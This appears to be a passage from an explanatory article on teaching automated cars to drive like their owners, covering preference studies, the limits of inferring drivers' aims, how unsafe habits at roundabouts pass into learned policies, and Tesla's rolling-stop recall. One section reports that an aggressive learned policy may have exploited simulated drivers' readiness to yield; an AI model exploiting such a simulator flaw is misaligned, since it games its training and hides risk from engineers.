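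The effect also depended on the task. It was significant for changing lanes ahead of a fast-approaching car and for turning left after a stop at the lights. When a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. None of the tasks was a roundabout, but the closest is probably the lane change ahead of a fast car, since it also involves judging a gap.

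Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving style, and the correlation between how defensively they thought they drove and how defensively they actually drove was only 0.40. Yet between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was their own, and the correlation between perceived and preferred style was 0.86. One student complained about their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Someone who asks for a car that drives like them may therefore be asking for a driving style that isn't their own. It's also possible that the students decided a ride was theirs because they liked it.

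Only 15 students took part, and 12 of them were aged 18 to 24. The simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the braking. They could only choose the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The statistical test also treats several ratings from one student as though they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Whoever demonstrated the aggressive and defensive styles had presumably practised more on the simulator than the students had, so some of the preference may have been for more skilful driving.

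A larger survey from Florida Atlantic University had a similar result, although it relies on what people say about themselves. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (2021), asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Answers scored 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for aggressive. Over six questions, the respondents' own driving averaged 0.48 and the driving they expected of the car averaged 0.38, a difference of roughly one step towards caution on one question. The difference was larger for women (0.47 against 0.34) than for men (0.50 against 0.44).

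Among respondents who trusted AI or self-driving cars, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. The result doesn't establish that, because a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. But if distrust explains part of the difference, the difference may shrink as people get used to automated cars.

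The survey results don't quite match the experiment's. Basu and colleagues found that people preferred the style they believed was their own, but the survey respondents asked for a milder style than the one they described as their own. Perhaps people are more cautious about an imaginary self-driving car than about one they have just ridden in, even in a simulator.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) describes a simulator study of how a car should position itself on the road. Some people preferred their own style, but most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. Participants also misjudged their own style and gave it mediocre ratings. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* cites two papers in favour of matching the driver's style and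 two in which all drivers preferred something more defensive. An engineer who had to guess would probably do best to make the car slightly more cautious than its owner, and then check whether the owner likes it.

### A taste for 3 seconds, or a mistake about 4

Suppose a driver enters a roundabout whenever the gap in traffic is at least 3 seconds and refuses anything shorter. The driver may judge gaps correctly and be content with 3 seconds, or may want 4 seconds but overestimate every gap by a third, so that 3 seconds look like 4. Both explanations predict the same choice at every gap, so they would fit even ten thousand runs equally well.

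A car with accurate sensors should enter at 3 seconds if the driver is content with 3, but wait for 4 if the driver wants 4, because there is no reason for it to copy the driver's misjudgement. With 1,800 vehicles an hour passing at random, the average wait is about 4 seconds under a 3-second rule and 9 seconds under a 4-second rule. Wrongly using 4 therefore delays the driver by an average of about 5 seconds per entry, while wrongly using 3 means the car keeps pulling out with up to a second less to spare than the driver meant to leave.

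Maximum-entropy IRL would infer 3 seconds, because it assumes that a driver's errors are random, but this driver errs in the same direction every time.

An engineer can compare the choices a driver makes when visibility is good and when it is poor, but can't tell from the recordings alone why they differ. Suppose the driver takes 4-second gaps by day and 3-second gaps at night. Maybe headlights make distances harder to judge, and the daytime choices show what the driver really wants. Or maybe the driver is keener to get home at night. To choose the first explanation, the engineer has to make the sensible assumption that darkness affects the driver's eyesight more than the driver's wishes.

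This sort of ambiguity matters more for a driver's preferences than it does in physics, because the car is going to act on those preferences. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions about everything, either will do in practice.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which stands for everything that turns the person's aims into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's policy is then

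$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer can see $\pi$ and wants to know $R$. But for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Here are four explanations of the driver who enters at 3 seconds:

| What the driver wants | How the driver pursues it | What a car with the same aim would do |
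|---|---|---|
| Gaps of at least 3 seconds | Judges gaps correctly | Enter at 3 seconds |
| Gaps of at least 4 seconds | Sees 3 seconds as 4 | Enter at 4 seconds |
| Nothing in particular | Acts out of habit | Anything |
| To enter gaps under 3 seconds and refuse longer ones | Always picks the worst option | Enter only gaps under 3 seconds |

Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. The theorem implies that for any policy the car adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

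Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor, the usual way to exclude implausible explanations like the one in the last row of the table, doesn't help here. It favours the simplest explanation, and they measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation (its Kolmogorov complexity). Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. "The driver wants nothing and does this out of habit" consists of the policy and almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed driver in the last row is no more complicated than the sensible driver in the first, because reversing both the aim and the planner takes only two minus signs.

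A believable account of a real driver needs a lot of detail. It might have to specify that the driver overestimates gaps by a third, by more at night and by less when the other vehicle is a lorry. A preference for simplicity counts against such an account.

There is a proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour. The results about simplicity require a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that believable explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They support this informally, partly with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds about it.

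The theorem doesn't prevent a car from predicting or copying the driver, and even assumes that the observer knows the driver's policy perfectly. The difficulty arises when the car has to correct the driver's mistakes or work out what the driver would want in a new situation.

People do judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. If a friend pulls out in front of a lorry, we assume they misjudged the gap, not that they wanted to be hit. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour) that observation alone can't supply. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

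### Adding assumptions about error

One response is to model the mistake explicitly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a method by Gong and Zhang (2020) that infers both a person's reward function and their possibly wrong beliefs about how the world works. For the roundabout driver, this method would estimate both the gap the driver wants and how much the driver overestimates gaps.

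The program can't separate those two numbers using the recordings alone, so it needs other evidence. An engineer could show the driver video clips of approaching cars and ask how long each would take to arrive. If the driver answers 4 seconds when the true time is 3, the misjudgement becomes the more likely explanation. This assumes that the driver judges gaps in a video the same way as gaps on the road.

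Another approach is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this when training language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. It varies $\beta$, the number that describes how reliably a person picks the better option, and lowers it where a cognitive bias is likely. A car could likewise give less weight to choices made at night. If the driver mistakes 3 seconds for 4 only in the dark, the estimate will move towards the daytime figure of 4. But if the driver makes the same mistake at all hours, lowering $\beta$ only makes the estimate of 3 seconds less certain, without indicating which way the driver is wrong.

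A third possibility is that mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose choices become, on average, as good as the best available strategy. Even then, an observer can be sure only of which action the learner prefers in each situation. The observer could tell that a driver prefers waiting to entering a 2-second gap, but not how strongly. A car needs the strength of that preference to weigh waiting against something new, like blocking a crossing. If the driver is assumed to be noisily rational, the strength can be inferred from how often the driver makes the worse choice. But the paper also notes that perfect noisy rationality would require people to know the exact value of every option, which they don't.

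Some mistakes don't disappear with practice. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns people who use AI systems, criticises earlier work for assuming that more data will clear up a person's errors. It first considers whether behaviour can reveal the bias at all. For the driver who always sees 3 seconds as 4, behaviour can't reveal it.

### Many reward functions for one driver

Even if engineers model the driver's errors correctly, the demonstrations will rule out some reward functions but usually still fit more than one. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the ambiguity remains even with infinite data, and its extent depends on how researchers assume people turn preferences into behaviour.

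Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling all the weights doesn't change the choices of a driver who always picks the best option. Other ambiguity is dangerous, as with the driver whose choices at one roundabout fitted both a 28-metre rule and a 3.5-second rule. Recording the driver at roundabouts with faster and slower traffic would distinguish the two rules. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee successful transfer, even if they don't fully identify the reward function. But variety doesn't help with a driver who misjudges gaps by the same proportion everywhere.

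Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, asked what a learner should do when it has only the demonstrations. It could pick any reward function that fits, which is optimistic, or guard against the worst one, which can be too conservative. They chose to average over the functions that fit, within certain bounds, and showed that this amounts to planning with a single average reward function, the *centroid*. For a driver who fits the maximum-entropy model, the centroid has a very simple form:

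$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

The reward for an action in a situation is the logarithm of how often the driver takes it there, which is the behaviour-cloning penalty with its sign reversed. If the driver always does the same thing in a situation, that action scores 1 and the alternatives score 0.

A car that plans with the centroid will therefore try to repeat what the driver did. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. When they reversed the effect of the movement commands, so that "left" moved right, the learner still tried to replay the demonstrated commands.

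Averaging evenly over everything the driver might want leads more or less back to copying, which is a problem for the idea that IRL captures aims that copying misses. The average depends on how the researchers weighted the possible aims, and they chose a weighting that would not favour any policy in advance. If a car is to do better than copying in new places, somebody has to add information, such as a short list of features that drivers plausibly care about.

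### Asking as well as watching

A passenger could provide more information by riding through the same roundabout twice, with different settings, and saying which ride was better. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu's dissertation, which followed the 2017 experiment, proposes learning from such comparisons instead of demonstrations. A single comparison contains much less information than a demonstration, so Basu also asks people why they prefer one ride. In simulations and user studies, asking why gave more accurate results than comparisons alone.

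Recordings can still provide a starting point. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) built a virtual decision-maker from human driving data and used it to choose which styles to try on a passenger. In simulation, the program learned faster and tried fewer unsuitable styles.

Comparisons between rides avoid the assumption that people want to be driven as they drive, but they don't correct for misjudged gaps. A person who mistakes a 3-second gap for a 4-second one from the driver's seat will probably do the same from the passenger seat, and will choose the ride that enters at 3 seconds. To find out what the person would want if they judged the gap correctly, the car would have to tell them its measured length, perhaps by replaying the entry with a timer on the screen.

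Passengers also give feedback when they take over. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for lower speed limits. The driver explained afterwards that they wanted the car to brake later and more smoothly. Replaying the four presses would have made the ride jerky.

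The system in that paper therefore assumes that corrections come late and go too far. It shifts the start of a correction back by up to 3 seconds, then averages the corrected speed with its own. If the car takes a roundabout at 20 km/h and the driver pushes it to 30, the car aims for about 25 next time. In a simulator study with 43 people, drivers were more satisfied with this version and intervened less. But earlier research by some of the same team found that drivers consistently corrected the car in a few curves and did not correct it in similar ones, so a correction at one roundabout may not apply to the next.

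Corrections are ambiguous as well as late. If a passenger brakes just as the car is about to enter ahead of a cyclist, they may want more room for the cyclist or a slower entry in general. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined corrections with speech. A language model interprets what the passenger says and estimates which features they mean, how far the weights should move and how clear the words were. The weight on each feature then changes according to

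$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta + \mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the correction changed the feature, $\mu$ is the change of weight that the words suggest, $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty about the words, and $\Lambda$ is how firmly the car holds on to the old weight.

For example, suppose the braking raises clearance from the cyclist by 0.3 and lowers progress by 0.3. With $\Lambda=1$, a system that uses only the correction would change the weights on clearance and progress by the same amounts. But the passenger also says "more room for the bike". These words clearly refer to clearance ($\mu=1$, $\sigma^2=0.25$), so its weight rises by 0.86 instead. The passenger didn't mention progress, so the car strongly limits changes to that weight ($\Lambda=100$, $\mu=0$, $\sigma^2=4$), and it falls by only 0.003.

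In a simulated road scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with corrections alone. Fifteen people then taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and their voices. QuickLAP learned more accurately than a system that used only corrections, and participants ranked it higher, although they didn't find it significantly easier to use. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

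However, each participant first watched the behaviour they were to teach. The study therefore tested whether people can communicate an aim they are given, which is easier than working out their own. Interpreting each remark also took roughly 3 to 6 seconds. At a roundabout, that would be too slow for the remark to help with the current gap, though it could improve the next entry.

Even when a car learns to please its passenger, the weights it learns may not describe what the passenger cares about. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, could check this because they invented the passengers. One of them, Bob, likes speed and dislikes acceleration and motion sickness, according to a fixed formula. The researchers simulated Bob with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. After each set of 256 motorway drives, the car had learned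 these weights from comparisons of Bob's average mood on different drives:

| Bob's susceptibility | Speed | Motion sickness | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 |
| Medium | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.152 |
| High | 0.550 | 0.027 | 0.423 |

The last row seems to show that Bob hardly minds feeling sick, although his formula penalises sickness just as heavily in all three cases. Mo and colleagues warn against reading the learned weights as the formula's coefficients. The car scores speed, acceleration and sickness differently from the formula. Acceleration also causes sickness, so a heavy weight on acceleration can indirectly penalise sickness too. Different sets of weights can therefore explain much the same comparisons.

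The car could still do its job on the simulated motorway, and average mood improved in seven of the nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility. But the motorway was straight, whereas much of the acceleration at a roundabout is sideways, so weights that were interchangeable on the motorway could produce quite different driving at a roundabout.

Another simulated passenger, Zoey, enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1 on a ten-point scale, when her mood collapses. When she was highly susceptible to sickness, one of the four test drives after training crossed that threshold, and her average score fell from 0.75 to −33. The car's weighted sum could represent only a gradual trade-off, not a limit. It would also be unable to represent a driver's refusal to take any gap under 3 seconds, however long the queue behind.

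## How unsafe habits pass into the learned policy

A car that learns from a person's demonstrations will copy some of that person's faults but not others, depending largely on how regular the faults are. A slip happens occasionally, while an unsafe habit is a choice that the driver makes repeatedly and that raises the risk of a crash or breaks a traffic rule.

### What cameras have recorded

Students at the University of Minnesota watched 216 hours of video from a two-lane roundabout in Richfield, Minnesota, and checked each entering vehicle for violations. *Effect of Signing and Lane Markings on the Safety* (Hourdos, Richfield and Acosta, 2014) reports that between 0.85% and 1.36% of vehicles failed to give way, depending on the year. Violations of all kinds, including changing lane at an exit and turning left from the outer lane, numbered between 3.9 and 5.3 per hundred vehicles.

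Among drivers who need to give way, the share who fail to do so must be higher than about 1%, because many vehicles enter when nobody is coming. Failures also rose and fell with the traffic over the day. Busy traffic gives drivers more chances to fail, and it may make them less patient. *Investigating the role of exiting vehicles and turn indicator usage* (Belz, 2017) cites research in which drivers forced their way into small gaps after a long wait or in heavy traffic.

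Drivers give way much less often when leaving a roundabout than when entering one. For *Improving Safety for People Walking and Biking at Roundabouts*, Savolainen, Gates and colleagues (2025) filmed 2,827 encounters at crossings on the arms of 16 Minnesota roundabouts. They staged most of these by having a researcher put one foot, or the front wheel of a bicycle, on the crossing. Drivers gave way in 82% of encounters at entries but only 39% at exits. At exits, they gave way to pedestrians 49% of the time and to cyclists 29% of the time.

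One roundabout, where only 4% of exiting drivers gave way, supplied about a fifth of the exit encounters. Without it, the overall exit figure would be about 48%. Savolainen and colleagues also warn against counting these failures to yield as violations, since the study didn't assess whether the law required each driver to do so.

The cyclists in that study were crossing the road, not riding round the circle, where the most dangerous moments come when a car enters or leaves. Some drivers may not look at cyclists for long enough. *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* (Robbins and Chapman, 2018), a simulator study of T-junctions, found that people looked at distant bicycles for less time than at distant motorcycles and cars.

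Many drivers also don't signal. In 40 hours of video from three single-lane roundabouts, Belz found that 53.5% of exiting drivers used their indicators in Vermont, 49.0% in Alaska and 36.9% in New York. American rules on this are unclear, and an Alaskan appeals court noted that the state's signalling regulations were older than its roundabouts.

Elsewhere, rates of rule-breaking can be far higher. *How Do Drivers Behave at Roundabouts in a Mixed Traffic?* (Abu Hamad, Hasiba and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of five roundabouts where about 90% of drivers broke at least one rule, most often by leaving without signalling or entering without giving way.

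All these figures describe traffic as a whole, not individual drivers. If 1% of vehicles fail to give way, every driver might fail once in a hundred entries, or one driver in a hundred might fail every time. The crash risk might be similar, but a car that learns from one person would behave very differently in the two cases.

### Why slips fade and habits stay

Early researchers of behaviour cloning noticed that a program could perform more smoothly than the person it had learned from, which they called the *clean-up effect*. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an example from a flight simulator and credits Michie and colleagues with the same finding in 1990. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, and a program fitted decision trees to the logs. The logs were full of stray control movements, caused by inconsistency and by correcting for lapses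 of attention. Pruning the trees, which removes branches that add little accuracy, seems to have removed the effects of these movements, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly.

Pruning doesn't remove a pilot's flying habits. One pilot might hold altitude with the throttle, the preferred method, and another by repeatedly tilting the nose up and down. Because of such differences, the researchers built a separate autopilot from each person's flights. An autopilot trained on the second pilot would presumably keep tilting the nose.

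An invented example shows both effects at a roundabout. A driver meets gaps of 2.5 and 4.5 seconds, each ten times with a car approaching and ten times with a bicycle approaching. The cloned policy takes whichever action the driver took more often.

| Approaching vehicle | Gap | Driver entered | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.5 s | 1 time in 10 | Always waits |
| Car | 4.5 s | 9 times in 10 | Always enters |
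| Bicycle | 2.5 s | 9 times in 10 | Always enters |
| Bicycle | 4.5 s | 10 times in 10 | Always enters |

The driver once pulled out in front of a car when the gap was too short and once waited for no reason, and the learned policy repeats neither mistake. But the driver also habitually pulls out in front of bicycles when the gap is 2.5 seconds, and the policy reproduces this habit without the one exception when the driver waited. The driver took ten of the twenty short gaps, and the policy would also take ten, but all of them would be in front of cyclists.

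Recording more runs reduces the effect of a driver's occasional slips, but not of their habits. Suppose a driver mistakenly takes 10% of the 2.5-second gaps ahead of approaching cars, and the policy copies whatever the driver did most often. After one such gap, the policy has a 10% chance of learning the slip. After three, the chance that most of them were slips is 2.8%, and after five it is 0.9%. More runs don't correct the policy if the driver pulls out in front of 90% of cyclists, or always enters at 3 seconds in the belief that the gap is 4.

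A policy that picks actions at random, in proportion to how often the driver chose them, repeats the driver's mistakes at the same rate, and a large neural network may memorise individual slips. Averaging the demonstrations removes errors only if they cancel out. If a driver usually passes cyclists at 1.5 metres but at 0.5 metres one time in ten, the averaged policy passes at 1.4 metres, which is slightly too close every time.

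A policy learned from a whole stream of traffic can turn a common fault into a universal one if it copies what most drivers do. Such a policy would never signal on leaving the New York roundabout, where 36.9% of drivers signalled, but would always signal on leaving the Vermont one, where 53.5% did. At the Minnesota exits, it would give way to no cyclists, while the drivers gave way to 29%.

In Savolainen and colleagues' footage, 52% of drivers gave way at an exit when a driver in the next lane did, compared with 5% when that driver kept going. A policy given information about the next lane might therefore learn to stop for a cyclist if a driver there had stopped first.

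Some faults depend on the road as well as the driver. At the Richfield roundabout, engineers changed the signs and lane markings, partly to help drivers choose the correct lane before entering. Left turns from the outer lane fell from 1.05% of vehicles to 0.53%, and were at 0.57% a year later. There was no comparison site, and an enforcement campaign ran at about the same time, so the changes may not explain the whole drop. But a car trained on recordings from before the change could keep turning left from the outer lane after its owner had stopped.

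### How a habit can do more harm in the car

Copying a driver's unsafe habit can increase the risk, because the recordings leave out part of what the driver did and the car may apply the rest in more situations than the driver did.

Unsafe habits pass into the policy partly because near misses usually carry no label. Behaviour cloning therefore treats an entry that forced a cyclist to brake as a correct example, just like an entry onto an empty road. The rounD dataset, which Abu Hamad and colleagues used, contains over six hours of drone video from three German roundabouts, with about 13,500 vehicles and no collisions. The lack of collisions is reassuring about the roundabouts but is weak evidence that any particular habit is safe. If a habit caused 50 crashes per million passages, and every driver in the recordings had it, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none.

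Engineers can look for near misses themselves. In *Extraction of Risk Knowledge from Time To Collision Variation in Roundabouts*, Deveaux, Higuchi and colleagues calculated the time to collision between vehicles following each other around a roundabout in the rounD dataset. They treated values of 1 to 2 seconds as a strong risk, because the average in crash statistics was 1.1 to 1.4 seconds when drivers braked before a crash. Many low values are harmless, since the car behind may leave before it catches up, so they also trained a model to predict whether a vehicle would take the next exit. The model was right 91% of the time.

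The method covers only vehicles already on the circle, so it would miss a case where a cyclist had to brake for an entering car. Engineers would need another measure for entries, and would then have to decide what to do with the examples it flagged. They could, for instance, train the car to avoid the behavior in those examples.

The recordings may also leave out what made a short gap tolerable. A driver might take a 2.5-second gap only after seeing the other driver slow down and look across. *Human decision-making at roundabouts* reports an experiment that tracked the eyes of pairs of drivers meeting at a simulated roundabout. The drivers often braked or accelerated shortly after looking at the other car, especially when they were close to the roundabout. A log of gaps and speeds would include the acceleration but not the look before it. A car that learned from such a log could take the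 same gap without checking whether the other driver has seen it.

Adding a camera that records the driver's eyes would help, but a glance doesn't prove that the driver took anything in. In *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, a study of junctions, drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 16 occasions, and on 11 of those they had looked directly at it.

Copying a driver's unsafe habits is particularly dangerous for cyclists. Suppose a driver enters 2.5 seconds ahead of a cyclist without noticing them. The recording equipment detects the cyclist, so the log pairs "bicycle 2.5 seconds away" with "enter". If this happens regularly, the car learns to pull out in front of cyclists it has detected, even though the driver would have waited if they had seen the cyclist.

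A car may offset some of this because it can watch every direction at once and start braking sooner than a person. Those advantages help only if its software responds well once something goes wrong, which Autoware often failed to do in Liu and colleagues' merging tests.

Inverse reinforcement learning can apply a driver's habit in places where the driver never showed it. Suppose the driver's penalty for delay is 1 point per second, and closeness is measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. At a quiet roundabout near home, the driver regularly enters ahead of a cyclist at a closeness of 0.4 instead of waiting 3 seconds. If the driver is deliberately trading closeness for time, the weight on closeness can be at most 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 points.

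The car then reaches a busier roundabout, where it can wait 10 seconds or enter with a closeness of 0.8. Even with a weight of 7.5, the penalty is 6 points for entering and 10 for waiting, so the car enters. The driver might never have entered there. Near home, they may not have noticed the cyclists, or may have known that cyclists there were always slowing for a hill. Menner and colleagues' planner did something similar with a fast driver's speed on tight bends.

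The harm from an unsafe habit also depends on how many cars have it. Suppose a habit causes one extra crash per million roundabout entries. A driver who makes 1,000 entries a year can expect one such crash in 1,000 years, so they will almost certainly never learn from experience that the habit is dangerous. If a manufacturer copies the habit into a million cars that each make as many entries as that driver, the fleet will have 1,000 extra crashes a year.

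Those crashes are extra only in comparison with cars that lack the habit. If all million owners already drove that way, letting the cars drive would not add any crashes. A car that learns only from its owner also doesn't pass that owner's habits to other cars, although many owners will teach their cars the same common faults. A large fleet does make such a fault easier to notice, because 1,000 crashes a year is nearly three a day. A manufacturer that traced the crashes to their cause could correct every car with one update, which would be much faster than retraining a million drivers.

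### A cautious teacher and an aggressive one

Changing the teacher's driving style while keeping everything else the same can show what passes from teacher to car. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021) did this in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, using a simulated left turn across busy traffic with no traffic lights. One expert, who used a keyboard to change the target speed and lane, drove cautiously in some runs, stopping to wait for a large enough gap, and aggressively in others, nudging forward until other cars gave way. The researchers kept 40 successful runs in each style and discarded the failures, so an aggressive nudge entered the training data only if it had worked.

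They then trained policies in several ways and tested each on 50 new streams of traffic. A test counted as a failure if the car crashed, left the road or took more than 40 seconds.

| Training | Style demonstrated | Success | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Aggressive | 72% | 14.9 s |
| Behaviour cloning | Cautious | 70% | 20.0 s |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Aggressive | 96% | 14.3 s |
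| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Cautious | 96% | 19.6 s |
| Reinforcement learning alone | None | 78% | 11.8 s |

The cloned policies took on the teacher's style, since the cautious one needed five seconds longer than the aggressive one. Yet their success rates differed by only one test out of 50. An engineer who compared only success and speed would choose the aggressive policy and see no sign that anything was wrong with it.

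Huang and colleagues suggest that the aggressive policy may have done so well in training by exploiting the simulated cars' tendency to yield to the learner even when it broke safety requirements. Real drivers might not yield as readily, and the success rate doesn't measure how often they would have had to brake.

In the combined method, the program gained a point for reaching its goal, lost one for a collision, and was penalized for straying from the cloned policy. This removed most of the failures but barely changed the difference in style. Practice with a reward for success can therefore make a policy succeed more often while it drives as aggressively as its teacher taught it to.

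The aggressive style was also easier to learn from few examples. With 10 demonstrations, the combined method succeeded in 92% of tests after aggressive teaching and 70% after cautious teaching. With 20, it succeeded in 94% and 80%, and the rates were equal only with 40. The researchers think that waiting for a gap is a subtler behaviour because it is unclear when to start moving. If that holds more generally, an owner who has recorded only a few runs would pass on an aggressive habit more easily than a cautious one.

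The program that learned without a human teacher, by reinforcement alone and with a small bonus for speed, rushed through the junction and had more collisions than the combined method. These results come from one person acting out two styles at a left turn. The researchers also tested a roundabout, but the expert demonstrated only one style there, aiming to get through quickly without a collision.

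### Whether assertive driving prevents crashes

Some human assertiveness may be worth copying. A car that stops when the driver behind expects it to go can cause a rear-end crash, and a car that drives like other drivers should be easier to predict. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) discusses whether the smallest acceptable gap should be 2 seconds or 5, and whether a car that waited for 10 would seem too timid. The acceptable gap may also differ between cities.

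Deveaux and colleagues cite some evidence for this concern from three sets of simulations that added automated cars to roundabout traffic. When more than half the cars were automated, rear-end conflicts fell. At lower shares, two of the studies found more conflicts. The third found fewer overall, but human drivers following automated cars caused a disproportionate share of the rear-end conflicts, compared with automated cars following human drivers. We would expect this if people misjudge the automated car in front, but the result depends on how the researchers modelled both kinds of driver.

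An assertive driver may not be easy for others to deal with. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) simulated a car entering a roundabout while another circulated, with starting positions taken from real traffic. They compared three policies for the entering car. The egoistic policy accounted only for the car's own speed, comfort and safety. The courteous policy was meant to avoid disturbing the other car's plans. The "confident" policy was meant to make one response by the other car clearly the most likely.

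| Policy | Average distance between cars | Average time to resolve the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 10.3 m | 4.4 s |
| Egoistic | 8.7 m | 4.6 s |
| Confident | 5.7 m | 5.2 s |

If the courteous car started ahead, it sped up to leave the other car more room, and if it started behind, it braked and gave way. The confident car tried to make the other driver predictable by slowing down to block the other car or speeding up to chase it, which produced the closest and slowest encounters.

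The circulating car knew exactly what the entering car would do, so the simulation leaves out much of the original concern. The simulation can't measure how much a real driver benefits from a familiar style. However, it shows that leaving more room needn't take more time.

A learned policy can copy the parts of human driving that help others without copying the parts that endanger them. The car can approach at a normal speed, move off promptly and not stop halfway, while still refusing a 2.5-second gap in front of a cyclist. The driver behind might have to wait longer, but would see an ordinary car waiting at the line.

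Some human habits, such as not signalling, make a car harder to predict. Belz looked at drivers who stopped for a car that was about to leave the roundabout and so wouldn't have crossed their path. At each roundabout, the departing car hadn't signalled in more than 80% of these cases. A car that copied a driver who never signals would cause more of these unnecessary stops.

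## Human habits and traffic law in cars on the road

Manufacturers can also build human habits into a car. In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll past stop signs, as many human drivers do. The software was a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

### Tesla's rolling stop

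The function worked at all-way stops, where every arm of the junction has a stop sign. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a car could pass through at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if seven conditions held. The driver had to have enabled the function in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with sufficient visibility, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

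Tesla drivers enabled rolling stops by choosing a driving profile. Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, reported that the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles both came with the notice that the car "may perform rolling stops". In Assertive mode, the car also followed other vehicles more closely and changed lanes more often, according to CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature*. So a driver who picked the middle setting, expecting ordinary driving, also got a manoeuvre that is illegal in most US states.

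The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. Tesla decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla removed the function with a software update.

In its defence, Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to rolling stops. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA replied that federal law bans the sale of vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, including "intentional design choices that are unsafe", as Insurance Journal reported in 2022. Tesla accepted in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, that the cars had a safety defect.

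The lack of known crashes is weaker evidence of safety than the function's 15 months of availability suggests, because only a few thousand cars had the software until the end of September 2021, and the number approached 60,000 only in January 2022. But NHTSA didn't point to any crash, and Tesla wrote in its report only that skipping the stop "may increase the risk of collision".

Rolling through also saved little time. Not counting the pause, a car that brakes from 5.6 mph to a standstill and pulls away again, both at 2 metres per second squared, loses about 1.25 seconds compared with one that rolls through at a steady 5.6 mph. At the 2 mph Musk described, the loss is less than half a second.

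Tesla chose to offer the rolling-stop function and set the conditions for it. Neither its recall report nor NHTSA's statements attribute the rolling stops to a neural network that learned them from drivers, so the case isn't evidence that cars learn this habit by imitation.

The case shows how a regulator treated a common but illegal driving habit. People tend to excuse a rolling stop when they are going slowly and nobody is around, and Tesla's conditions for allowing one closely resemble that excuse. But a typical stop-sign law has no exception for empty junctions, and a driver or a car's software can misjudge whether one is empty. Stumpf points out that the function depended on the software correctly recognising the type of junction, the speed limits and everyone nearby. A full stop gives the car a little longer to detect a cyclist it missed at first.

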